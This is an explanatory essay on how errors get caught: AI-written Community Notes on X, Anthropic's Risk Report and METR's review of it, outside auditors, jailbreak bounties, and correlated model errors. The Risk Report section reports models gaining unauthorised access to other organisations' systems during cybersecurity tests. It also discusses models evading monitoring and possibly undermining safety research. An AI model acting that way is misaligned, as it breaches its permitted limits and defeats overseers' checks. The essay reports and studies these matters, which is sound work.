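Both studies also leave out any fake that nobody recognised. Drolsbach and colleagues used a language model to rate the posts and found AI-generated misinformation less believable than other misinformation. This may be partly because contributors overlook the convincing fakes.

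Very little is known about AI-written text on X. Of the AI-generated posts that Drolsbach and colleagues found, only 12.6%, or about 760 over two years, had no image or video attached, and some of those linked to a fake picture or video. This surely doesn't mean that AI-written text is rare on X, because a paragraph by a language model usually looks like any other, whereas a synthetic video may have visible flaws. A contributor can also correct a false statement without knowing or caring whether a model wrote it, and these figures would not include that note.

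### What agreement buys

The designers of Community Notes deliberately accepted low coverage. In their paper on Birdwatch, the program's earlier name, they wrote that they valued precision (the share of displayed notes that deserve to be shown) over recall (the share of misleading posts that get a note). A wrong note on a popular post would misinform millions and give those it went against a reason to distrust every other note. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, who leads the program, recalls wanting something that could be "found helpful, even by people who normally disagree" on a subject as divisive as COVID.

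There is some evidence that this worked. One study of notes about COVID vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate, which is impressive for volunteers writing about a contentious subject, though the study covered only that subject. In an experiment by Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues, people across the political spectrum trusted Community Notes more than simple labels that called a post misleading. They seem to have done so mainly because the notes included an explanation, which professional fact-checkers can also write.

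De la Fuente and colleagues think X may not be able to have both trust and wide coverage. If X displayed more notes on divisive subjects, people on the losing side of each dispute might stop trusting the program. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. The current rule also gives people who dislike a correction a lot of power to block it. Mohammadi and colleagues cite simulations in which a small fraction of biased raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

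Replies, which don't need raters to agree, can appear much faster than notes. Another study they cite examined over 2.2 million posts and found that 99.3% of the misleading ones had a reply debunking them within two hours, whereas Community Notes took 24 hours on average to appear. So someone usually notices a misleading post quickly. But anyone can reply, so readers have to work out which replies to believe, while the rating process for notes does that sorting for them.

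The need for agreement accounts for only part of the delay. In the data on images and videos, the median time until someone proposed the first note was 8 to 12 hours. In ISD's data, the median time until a note appeared was 15.6 hours. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more than half of the wait may pass before there is any note to rate. X could shorten that part without lowering its standard of agreement. Professional fact-checkers already seem to help, since notes that link to their work appear about 90 minutes sooner on average, according to the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita. Since September 2025, X has also let AI models propose notes, which people then rate.

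## Community Notes written by AI

X began accepting notes from automated accounts in September 2025. A year later, six of these accounts, all run by X, wrote 55% of the notes that raters found helpful enough to display, as DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing*. People still rate the notes, so the program is now a large-scale test of whether volunteers can check AI-written text before most readers see it.

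### How an AI writer gets in

An AI writer needs an X account with a verified phone number and email address. X sends it posts that users have asked about, either by requesting a note or by replying with a question like "@grok is this true?" The writer proposes a note or skips the post. X labels the note as AI-generated, contributors rate it, and the usual bridging algorithm determines whether X displays it.

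Miller and colleagues describe the entry test, which covers a writer's 50 latest notes. At least 95% must have working links, and an automatic classifier must find at least 98% free of abuse. A third check uses a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. None of these checks tests whether a note is true, so a writer could pass with links to pages that don't support its notes.

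After that, X limits how many notes each writer can submit a day based on its success rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by its total notes. A writer with a rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit the maximum of 500. Of 65 accounts that started the test, 32 went on to submit notes for rating.

### Notes that Grok drafts and people revise

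In February 2026 X added collaborative notes. When a contributor with a good record flags a post, Grok, the company's own language model, drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes. Once a draft has at least five ratings, the algorithm scores it, and Grok may write a new version that takes the suggestions into account.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of notes written by early May, on 10,600 posts. The feedback helped, since final versions scored higher than first drafts. Suggestions that disputed a draft's main claim were among the most useful. But nearly half of all suggestions had neither a link nor a checkable claim. Grok adopted 38% of criticisms of sources but only about 1% of suggestions that expressed a moral or personal opinion.

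Only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful and were shown to the public, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. X counts each version as a separate note, which may understate the success rate of collaborative notes. But even if every Helpful version was on a different post, only about 3% of the posts with collaborative notes got one.

The main problem seems to be a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the median human note had 23. Each new version starts with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version rated the second. A revision can add an error as well as remove one, as Roberts's correction to the Hawaiʻi electricity report did, and most people who knew the earlier draft never see the revision.

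### A field test on the same posts

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It skipped 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and 7% because there was too little evidence. It wrote each note without access to any others on the post, and software then checked the note's links, length and predicted reception.

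The AI writer produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. More than 42,000 contributors rated the notes. X displayed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes.

However, the AI writer started late, because X sent it a post only after enough users had flagged it. Where a post had both kinds of note, people had written two-thirds of theirs before the AI note appeared. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore made two other comparisons:

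- They modelled each individual rating, allowing for the rater's political leaning and general generosity. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre gave AI notes about 0.10 more than human notes. The advantage shrank among people with stronger views, especially on the right.
- They kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, and recalculated the scores. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The share of notes that would have been Helpful did not differ significantly.

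People and AI writers choose different posts, so the second comparison uses notes on the same post, rated by the same people. Some differences remain. A rater may have learned something from the first note before reading the second. The AI writer also skipped posts for which it found too little evidence, and a person with local or specialist knowledge might have done well on those.

The advantage of AI notes over human notes is also small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the pairs got equal ratings. The AI note was rated higher in 16% of pairs and the human note in 13%.

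### The R Street comparison

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, published a much larger comparison in June 2026. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 active AI accounts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated Helpful | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated Helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
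| Median time from writing to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used per Helpful note | 304 | 908 |

The 88.8% figure excludes the four-fifths of AI notes that had no verdict. The first row also overstates AI's advantage, because Purnell did not match the posts that AI and human writers covered. AI writers choose from posts that other users have already flagged, while people can write about anything, including obscure cryptocurrency scams. About 18% of the human notes said that the post was not misleading, an option AI writers don't have. The small advantage that Li and Bakker found is probably closer to the real difference in quality.

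Raters complained most often that AI notes were unnecessary. They gave this reason in 51% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a cartoon character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Such notes do little harm if raters reject them, but they use up the raters' time.

### Who runs the bots

In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that eight AI writers wrote 5–10% of the notes displayed each day. By the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of displayed notes, according to the news site Indicator, which thought hobbyists and researchers ran them.

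In September, X's engineers published a paper about their own software, the Community Writer. DiResta found that the six accounts using it wrote more than 90% of all AI notes that month. Community Notes was originally meant to let users, not the company, decide which posts needed correcting. The users who rate notes still have the final say, but the company's software now writes most of the notes they approve.

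According to Miller and colleagues, X's Community Writer uses only the public interface and faces the same limits as other bots. But X can afford to draft huge numbers of notes and can search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay. Raters find about 9% of the Community Writer's notes Helpful, a rate similar to that of other leading bots.

Relying on one writer also makes its mistakes matter more. A human contributor who misunderstands how vaccine trials work may get a few notes wrong, but the same error in the Community Writer could affect every note it writes on the subject.

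### The shortage of raters

The argument for AI writers is that people wrote too few notes and wrote them too late. AI has helped with both problems. The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers started. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post in June 2026, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

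But a note still has to wait for raters. Purnell found that the median time from writing to verdict was about six hours, and nearly the same for AI and human notes, so even a note drafted instantly would usually leave a misleading post uncorrected for hours.

In October 2026, DiResta put the share of notes without a verdict at 88%, roughly where it had been for three years. CJR had put it at well over three-quarters in November 2025. Because the number of proposed notes has grown, a stable share means that raters now reach more verdicts.

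X achieved this partly by limiting how many notes raters had to review. In June the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, after other models had removed those that raters seemed unlikely to approve. Another model tracks incoming ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. As a result, the Community Writer's notes made up 41% of those proposed but received only 22% of the ratings. But these models select for expected approval, so an accurate but unpopular note may be removed before most raters see it.

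More ratings would not produce agreement. Purnell estimates that if volunteers rated 7,040 neglected AI notes, 6,193 of them would become Helpful. That estimate is probably much too high, because it assumes that all 7,040 would receive a verdict. Most human-written notes with ten or more ratings had no verdict because the raters disagreed.

In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the Los Angeles mayoral count against Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement disputed it. People and bots proposed notes, but none passed. Many state and local government websites also block automated visitors, so DiResta's own bot often has to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official has already published.

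### Whether raters check the sources

None of these studies observed whether raters open the links in a note. In Li and Bakker's study, raters who liked a note said it had good sources more often when AI wrote it (58%) than when a human did (51%). Independent ratings of the cited websites were also slightly higher for the AI notes. But a rater can recognise Reuters from the link alone, without checking whether the article supports the note.

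In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used language models to judge health notes that raters had found Helpful. The models judged that only 73% cited relevant evidence, represented it faithfully and were useful. The researchers conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. That may be right, but the judges were models, and a note could fail without being wrong. The study of COVID vaccine notes, which found 97% entirely accurate, suggests a much lower error rate. Both studies used notes from before AI writers arrived.

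Two other studies suggest that raters prefer simple notes and simple problems. *Truth with a Twist* (2026) found that notes that oversimplified causes or consequences tended to get slightly higher ratings. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) studied about 2,250 posts on vaccines and asked 382 people how hard the claims would be to check. Posts with harder claims were less likely to get a displayed note. Wack and colleagues think raters avoid the effort, but they inferred this from the pattern of notes, and harder claims may also cause more disagreement.

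If raters reward fluency, AI writers could make the problem worse. X trained one of the Community Writer's models on what raters had previously found helpful, so the model would learn to produce whatever they reward, accurate or not.

### Errors in AI notes

Nobody seems to have published an audit of how many displayed AI notes are wrong. CJR found numerous inaccurate or misleading proposed notes. One said an incident in September 2025 had happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended, and another called him a private citizen. Raters kept both from appearing. This is encouraging, but almost any rater could have spotted these errors, so it is weak evidence that raters would catch subtler ones.

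A rejected note can still do harm, because contributors see proposed notes before anyone approves them. In October 2025, a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated MSNBC's new video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. The bot eventually acknowledged its mistake.

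### Whether people stop writing

By March 2026 there was no sign that AI was driving human writers away. Purnell counted about 60,000 to 70,000 human-written notes in each full month, with no downward trend.

However, fewer human-written notes seem to reach the public. If X displayed 100 notes a day before AI writers started, an 86% increase would bring the total to 186. The Community Writer's 55% share would be about 102, leaving at most 84 from people, about a sixth fewer than before. This estimate is rough because the two percentages cover slightly different weeks.

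People may be writing fewer notes because someone who sees a good AI note has little reason to write another, rather than because they are giving up. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human-proposed note. But 30% had no AI-proposed note, so X would lose many corrections if human writers left.

### Whether AI could rate notes too

Since raters are scarce, a natural next step could be to have models rate the notes too. The most relevant test comes from Weibo, a Chinese social network with a similar program in which the platform, not the crowd, approves the notes. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) had four language models score 2,000 notes for qualities such as evidence and objectivity, and compared their scores with those of human annotators.

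The correlations between the models' scores and the human scores were only 0.21 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. At 0.25, a model's scores account for about 6% of the variation in the human scores. All four models scored notes too low. GPT-6 Astra's scores for evidence, for example, were 1.7 points too low on a five-point scale.

This doesn't show that models are bad judges of accuracy. Smaller models trained for the task did no better, which may mean that the human scores were inconsistent and hard to predict. The annotators also weren't ordinary contributors, so a model might predict ratings on X better. But the results on X are not very encouraging either. In June, X's models removed five-sixths of the Community Writer's drafts, and raters still found only 9% of the remaining notes Helpful, although many of the others had too few ratings.

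Models could still help by choosing which notes people rate first. Letting models rate the notes instead of people would be riskier, especially if Grok rated notes it had written, because it might miss the same errors twice. Replacing human raters would also remove the only people outside X who have to approve the company's notes.

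## AI developers' safety reports: what outsiders can and cannot check

Outsiders have much less evidence for checking an AI company's claim that its model is safe than for checking a Community Note, where they can read the post and open the link. They can use a released model and see its answers, but the company holds most of the evidence about how the model behaves in training or in the company's own research, so outsiders depend on what the company publishes.

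Anthropic publishes some of this evidence in a regular Risk Report. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), came out on August 14, runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models as of July 15. One section deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low.

### METR's review of the misalignment section

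METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version had passages that the public one lacks, including real examples of worrying behaviour by models and how the company's monitoring had responded. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) summarises the findings in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six people from METR employee-level access").

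METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave little credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. This reassurance is weak because it may not hold for the next model. METR called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment.

Its main objection is to the first claim in Anthropic's argument, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave without being detected by the company's checks. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned before the company checks it, and the checks find nothing. That result lowers the chance to about 1% if the checks would catch a misaligned model 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if they would catch it 20% of the time.

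Anthropic supported the claim with a benchmark that METR considered a poor measure of whether a model could evade monitoring inside the company. The benchmark left out some kinds of deception that later appeared in real incidents. Some incidents also fit a category the report had called unlikely: severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations. METR was therefore not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a high risk if there had been one.

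The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that models were more likely to undermine the company's safety research. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items, have someone test the whole monitoring system by trying to get past it, and consider the risk that AI distorts the company's safety decisions.

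Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Its comments before publication led to small changes in wording and a better method for one of METR's experiments, but METR kept all its conclusions. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply. In the Risk Report, it had already raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

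### Errors that readers cannot catch

A careful reader of the public report could have questioned the benchmark, but could not have discovered that the monitoring had performed worse than the report implied, because the report did not include the examples. In the formula for the chance that someone notices an error, *p* is therefore zero for this error for every member of the public, and adding more readers does not raise the chance.

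The clearest case concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic watches for a doubling of the pace as an early warning that AI might start to improve itself too fast to control. It wrote in its public report that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic put the central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

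The public statement was arguably true, and outsiders could not have seen how close the number was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said the July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

METR published its own assessment of the speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, November 5. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. They still have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence means.

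Some errors are discovered only because a company prepares its records for an outsider. On July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the company about the incidents, and his office complained in a follow-up letter that it had not fully answered whether there were others.

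Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Casar was right to ask whether the known incidents were the only ones, but answering that question required access to the transcripts.

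METR found a smaller mistake when it reviewed the previous Risk Report, from February. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about whether a model could automate research, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR (2026) also criticised the survey's size and wording. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version, and published its review both before and after the expected changes so that readers could compare them.

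Readers can still draw useful findings from what a company publishes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, connected two separate parts of the company's 186-page report and found that the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating had all occurred where automated monitoring covered only a tiny share of the traffic. This required no special access.

### Why companies withhold evidence

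In its first such report, Anthropic (2025) said it removed text that would have made misuse easier and text that was commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify releasing it. The company has since given more specific reasons for removing text. It omitted certain weaknesses in its monitoring from the August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where a future model might learn about them. It said it redacted METR's November assessment to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

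These are reasonable grounds for redaction. A full description of a monitoring system's gaps would help anyone who wanted to exploit them, and curl's maintainers also keep serious flaws private until they have a fix. But a company could cite the same grounds to redact a passage that is merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell the difference, so someone outside the company has to keep comparing the redacted and unredacted versions. METR (2025) did this and found the redactions justified on balance, but a year later it wanted four items released.

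Anthropic gave its own model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model took 24 minutes and began its review by acknowledging a conflict of interest, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. A check like this may catch careless omissions, but it can't reassure a reader who suspects a deliberate one, because the company chose and trained the reviewer and decided what to do with its answer.

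The headline of that article refers to a failure that Anthropic itself disclosed. For eleven months, the contractors who rate its models' answers had used the models without the filters that block dangerous biological material. The setting that removed the filters also switched off the records that would have shown the problem. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The public would probably never have learned of the failure if the company had not disclosed it.

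### Reporting flaws in the models themselves

Outsiders can find problems in a model by using it, and some developers pay them to do so, much as curl once paid for security reports. Developers differ in which problems they pay for. When OpenAI announced its bug bounty in April 2023, it offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws in its software but excluded problems with the content of its models' answers. A user who found that ChatGPT invented court cases could send feedback but not claim a reward.

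Other bounties cover the model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported two tests of filters meant to stop a model from helping with weapons. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguard across all the forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a later version to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The results show that thousands of hours without a success are weak evidence that a safeguard will hold against the next few hundred people, but they don't show that the second group was better, because the two versions differed.

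Both kinds of bounty look for what the developer has asked about. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a broader system:

1. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow shared rules, so that a developer could reproduce and sort the reports more easily.
2. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
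3. A shared body would pass each report to every developer and other organisation that the flaw might affect.

The legal promise matters because testing a model for dangerous behaviour can break the company's terms of use. The third proposal matters because a flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models too. The system could in principle catch anything an ordinary user can observe, including bias and false medical advice. But it is a proposal, so it has no detection rate, and curl's experience suggests that triage would be the hard part. A model may also give a different answer when the developer repeats the test.

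Most people who have a bad experience with AI will never fill in a form to report it, though they may complain online. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They left out comments because their data included only some of them. A language model then picked out about 575,000 posts on harms from AI and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions. The team, most of whom work at Google, found growing concern about AI agents leaking private information, employers adopting AI too early, and grief when a company shuts down an AI companion.

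For comparison, the AI Incident Database has about 1,600 reports from news, industry and researchers. Reddit offers far more material, but much more of it is irrelevant. In a check of 100 posts, 70% of those the filter had selected were about AI harms. At that rate, about 400,000 of the 575,000 selected posts would be relevant. Rowe and colleagues also report that the filter caught 97% of the relevant posts in the check. That figure is probably too high for the full collection, because the filter had selected half of the posts in the sample but only a tenth of those in the collection. The results imply that one of the 50 rejected posts in the sample was relevant. If the same proportion held for all five million rejected posts, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught roughly 80%. This estimate is based on a single post, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

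Nobody checked whether the events described in the Reddit posts happened, and Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more often American than the general public. Rowe and colleagues treat the posts as early warnings to investigate. The method can detect a harm that thousands of people feel and no safety team thought to test for, but not one that users don't notice, such as a model quietly doing worse work on safety research inside the company.

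### Outside auditors by December 31

Appointed reviewers can look for those hidden problems. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline follows from a voluntary accord the companies signed in September.

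Anthropic had already started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic selects for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
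| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Their findings without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information |
| 3 (METR's new team) | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see | Much the same as in tier 2 |

The most obvious gain is access. The third tier includes the training process and the safeguards in operation, though even this tier normally excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

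Appointing an auditor also makes someone responsible for checking. Public review most often fails because no one has that responsibility, as with the bibliography of South Africa's AI policy, which nobody had a duty to read. An auditor with a contract must check and can keep asking questions until the company answers. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the February Risk Report, it received 110 pages of extra material and, over two months, answers to more than 70 questions. Some appointments allow less time. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic could edit the summary of the assessment before METR signed off on it.

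The main worry is whether outside evaluators are independent of the developers they assess. METR, one such evaluator, has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, that accountants with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom governments place inside large banks, but those examiners answer to the government.

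METR has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, even though the terms at the time let Anthropic block publication. This is some evidence of its independence, but METR also agreed each time that the risk was low. A harder test will come when an evaluator concludes that the risk is high and that a profitable model should not be released. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing that conclusion, but it can remove certain categories of detail and has the final say on what falls into them. METR is then allowed to say what access it had.

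Funding outside evaluations is also a problem. METR took no payment for its work on Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic is discussing arrangements in which nonprofit evaluators use their own funds. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. It would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet.

Appointing reviewers also narrows the range of people who review. Six people from one organisation, bound by contract and kept apart from their own colleagues, will have more in common than 339 strangers or the users of 1,000 Reddit forums. They are likely to concentrate on the catastrophic risks their contract covers, and may never hear from someone whose AI companion has disappeared. Anthropic says it wants several evaluators at the highest tier, each publishing its own analysis, which would help if they come from different backgrounds.

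No common standard yet defines what a company must show its auditors or what the auditors must report. The White House has set January 31, 2027, as the deadline for minimum standards on the companies' internal controls, a month after the auditors are due to be hired.

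## Why more reviewers do not find proportionally more errors

Public review depends on four steps, and different cases failed at different steps. In this table, "held" means a step worked for most of the errors at issue, and "broke" means it failed for most of them.

| Case | Someone looks | Someone notices | Someone sorts | Correction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Held | Held for references, not for substance | Held | Held |
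| Hawaiʻi electricity report | Held | Partly: the author apparently found the AI error | Partly: some disputes need experts | Partly |
| HHS grant conditions | Held | Held | Held, in court | Partly: too late for the cancelled grants |
| Security reports to curl | Held | Held | Broke for a time | Held for serious flaws |
| NeurIPS references | Broke until GPTZero's scan | Held once it scanned | Held | Broke |
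| Community Notes by people | Held for popular posts | Partly | Broke | Broke |
| Community Notes by AI | Held for flagged posts | Partly | Broke | Partly: quicker to write, no quicker to rate |
| Anthropic's August Risk Report | Held | Broke for withheld evidence | Partly: METR could, the public could not | Unclear |

These are rough judgements, and they probably flatter public review, because several of the cases became known only after someone had found an error.

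More readers would have solved few of these problems. Community Notes and curl had enough people making reports but too few judging them, and readers of Anthropic's report lacked evidence.

### Whether people assume that someone else has checked

A common explanation for why nobody looks is the bystander effect, in which each member of a group may leave a shared task to the others. Some of the best evidence comes from Meta, where programmers can ask a whole team to review a change to the company's code without naming anyone. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, ran a randomised trial with 12,500 programmers. For half of them, software picked one suitable reviewer whenever they named only a team. This cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%, without significantly reducing the time reviewers spent on each change.

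However, the trial measured delay rather than missed errors. A named reviewer may also act sooner simply because the task is on their list, regardless of what they had assumed about their colleagues.

Research on news headlines supports the effect but not the usual explanation for it. Columbia Business School describes eight experiments by Youjung Jun, Rachel Meng and Gita Johar in which people could flag doubtful statements for fact-checking. In one, half the participants saw the usernames of 102 other people supposedly logged on. Across the experiments, people flagged 35% fewer statements on average when they thought others were present.

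The researchers' evidence mostly favoured the explanation that people feel safer in a crowd and become less vigilant, rather than that they leave the work to others. Columbia Business School's *Fake news finds fertile ground online* notes that the data do not directly show that people assumed someone else was checking. Checking fell even when participants knew that they would work and earn rewards independently. In another test, among participants in a group, those who first did an exercise to make them vigilant checked nearly twice as many statements as those who did not.

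Kelley and colleagues report that people also say they skip checks on AI output because they trust the model, use it only for unimportant tasks, or think checking would defeat the purpose of saving time. But most were probably describing answers that only they would see, so they had nobody else to rely on.

Even if each person became 35% less likely to check a claim, a crowd would still be more likely to check it than one person alone. If one person alone has a 10% chance of checking a claim, ten people with a 6.5% chance each have a 49% chance that at least one of them checks it, compared with 65% without the drop. The effect is roughly like losing a third of the readers, and it matters most when only two or three people were likely to look.

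### Errors that no one in the group can see

Even when people do look, four reviewers who each find 30% of the errors will together find fewer than 76% if some errors are harder to see than others. In an extreme case, each reviewer finds half the errors with probability 0.6 and never finds the other half. The average is still 0.3, but the group's results are very different:

| Reviewers | Share found if all errors have *p* = 0.3 | Share found if half have *p* = 0.6 and half have *p* = 0 |
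|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 8 | 94% | 50% |
| 16 | over 99% | 50% |

Four reviewers find 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or about 49%, of the errors, and no number of reviewers finds more than half. This limit cannot be predicted from the first reviewer's detection rate, because that rate is 30% in both columns.

Someone could find almost any real error, but a particular group of reviewers may be unable to. Fifty economists might all miss a mistake about how a gas turbine works, while one engineer would see it immediately. Whether a new reviewer helps therefore depends on how much they differ from the people who have already looked.

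### Whether AI models miss the same errors

Running a document through several AI models is much cheaper than recruiting several experts, but it helps only if the models miss different errors.

There is good evidence that models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

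Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked wrong answers as right when it would have given the same ones. A model that reviews an AI-written report could approve a false claim for the same reason. However, the models in this study are now old, and some questions may have one tempting wrong answer that would also mislead people.

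*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors that correlate at *r*, their average is about as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. Three models at 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three people at 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

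Tests on research papers are closer to public review, and their results are more encouraging. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 planted errors, 20 more than the best model found alone. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, found only 57 by itself but added more to the best model's list than any other system did. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for the best model.

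Even so, the systems missed some of the same errors. If the best systems from five different makers had missed errors independently, all five would have missed only about two of the 100. But all eleven systems in the comparison missed the same seven.

It is less clear whether running one model several times helps. Litvak found no gain from three runs, though he did not vary the settings that make a model's answers more random. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested whether an AI system could find contradictions in papers. The largest improvement came from combining two of the system's reviews instead of using one, and accuracy kept rising up to six reviews, the most tested.

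People may still differ from each other more than models do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how models and experts assessed papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name similar limitations, while different experts generally named different, complementary ones.

That advantage may be shrinking as people use models to write their reviews. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to list the criticisms in each review and match those that described the same problem. Overlap is the number of shared criticisms divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, the average overlap between two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Each reviewer made slightly more criticisms, but a third review added an average of only 5.5 that were missing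 from the other two, down from 6.1.

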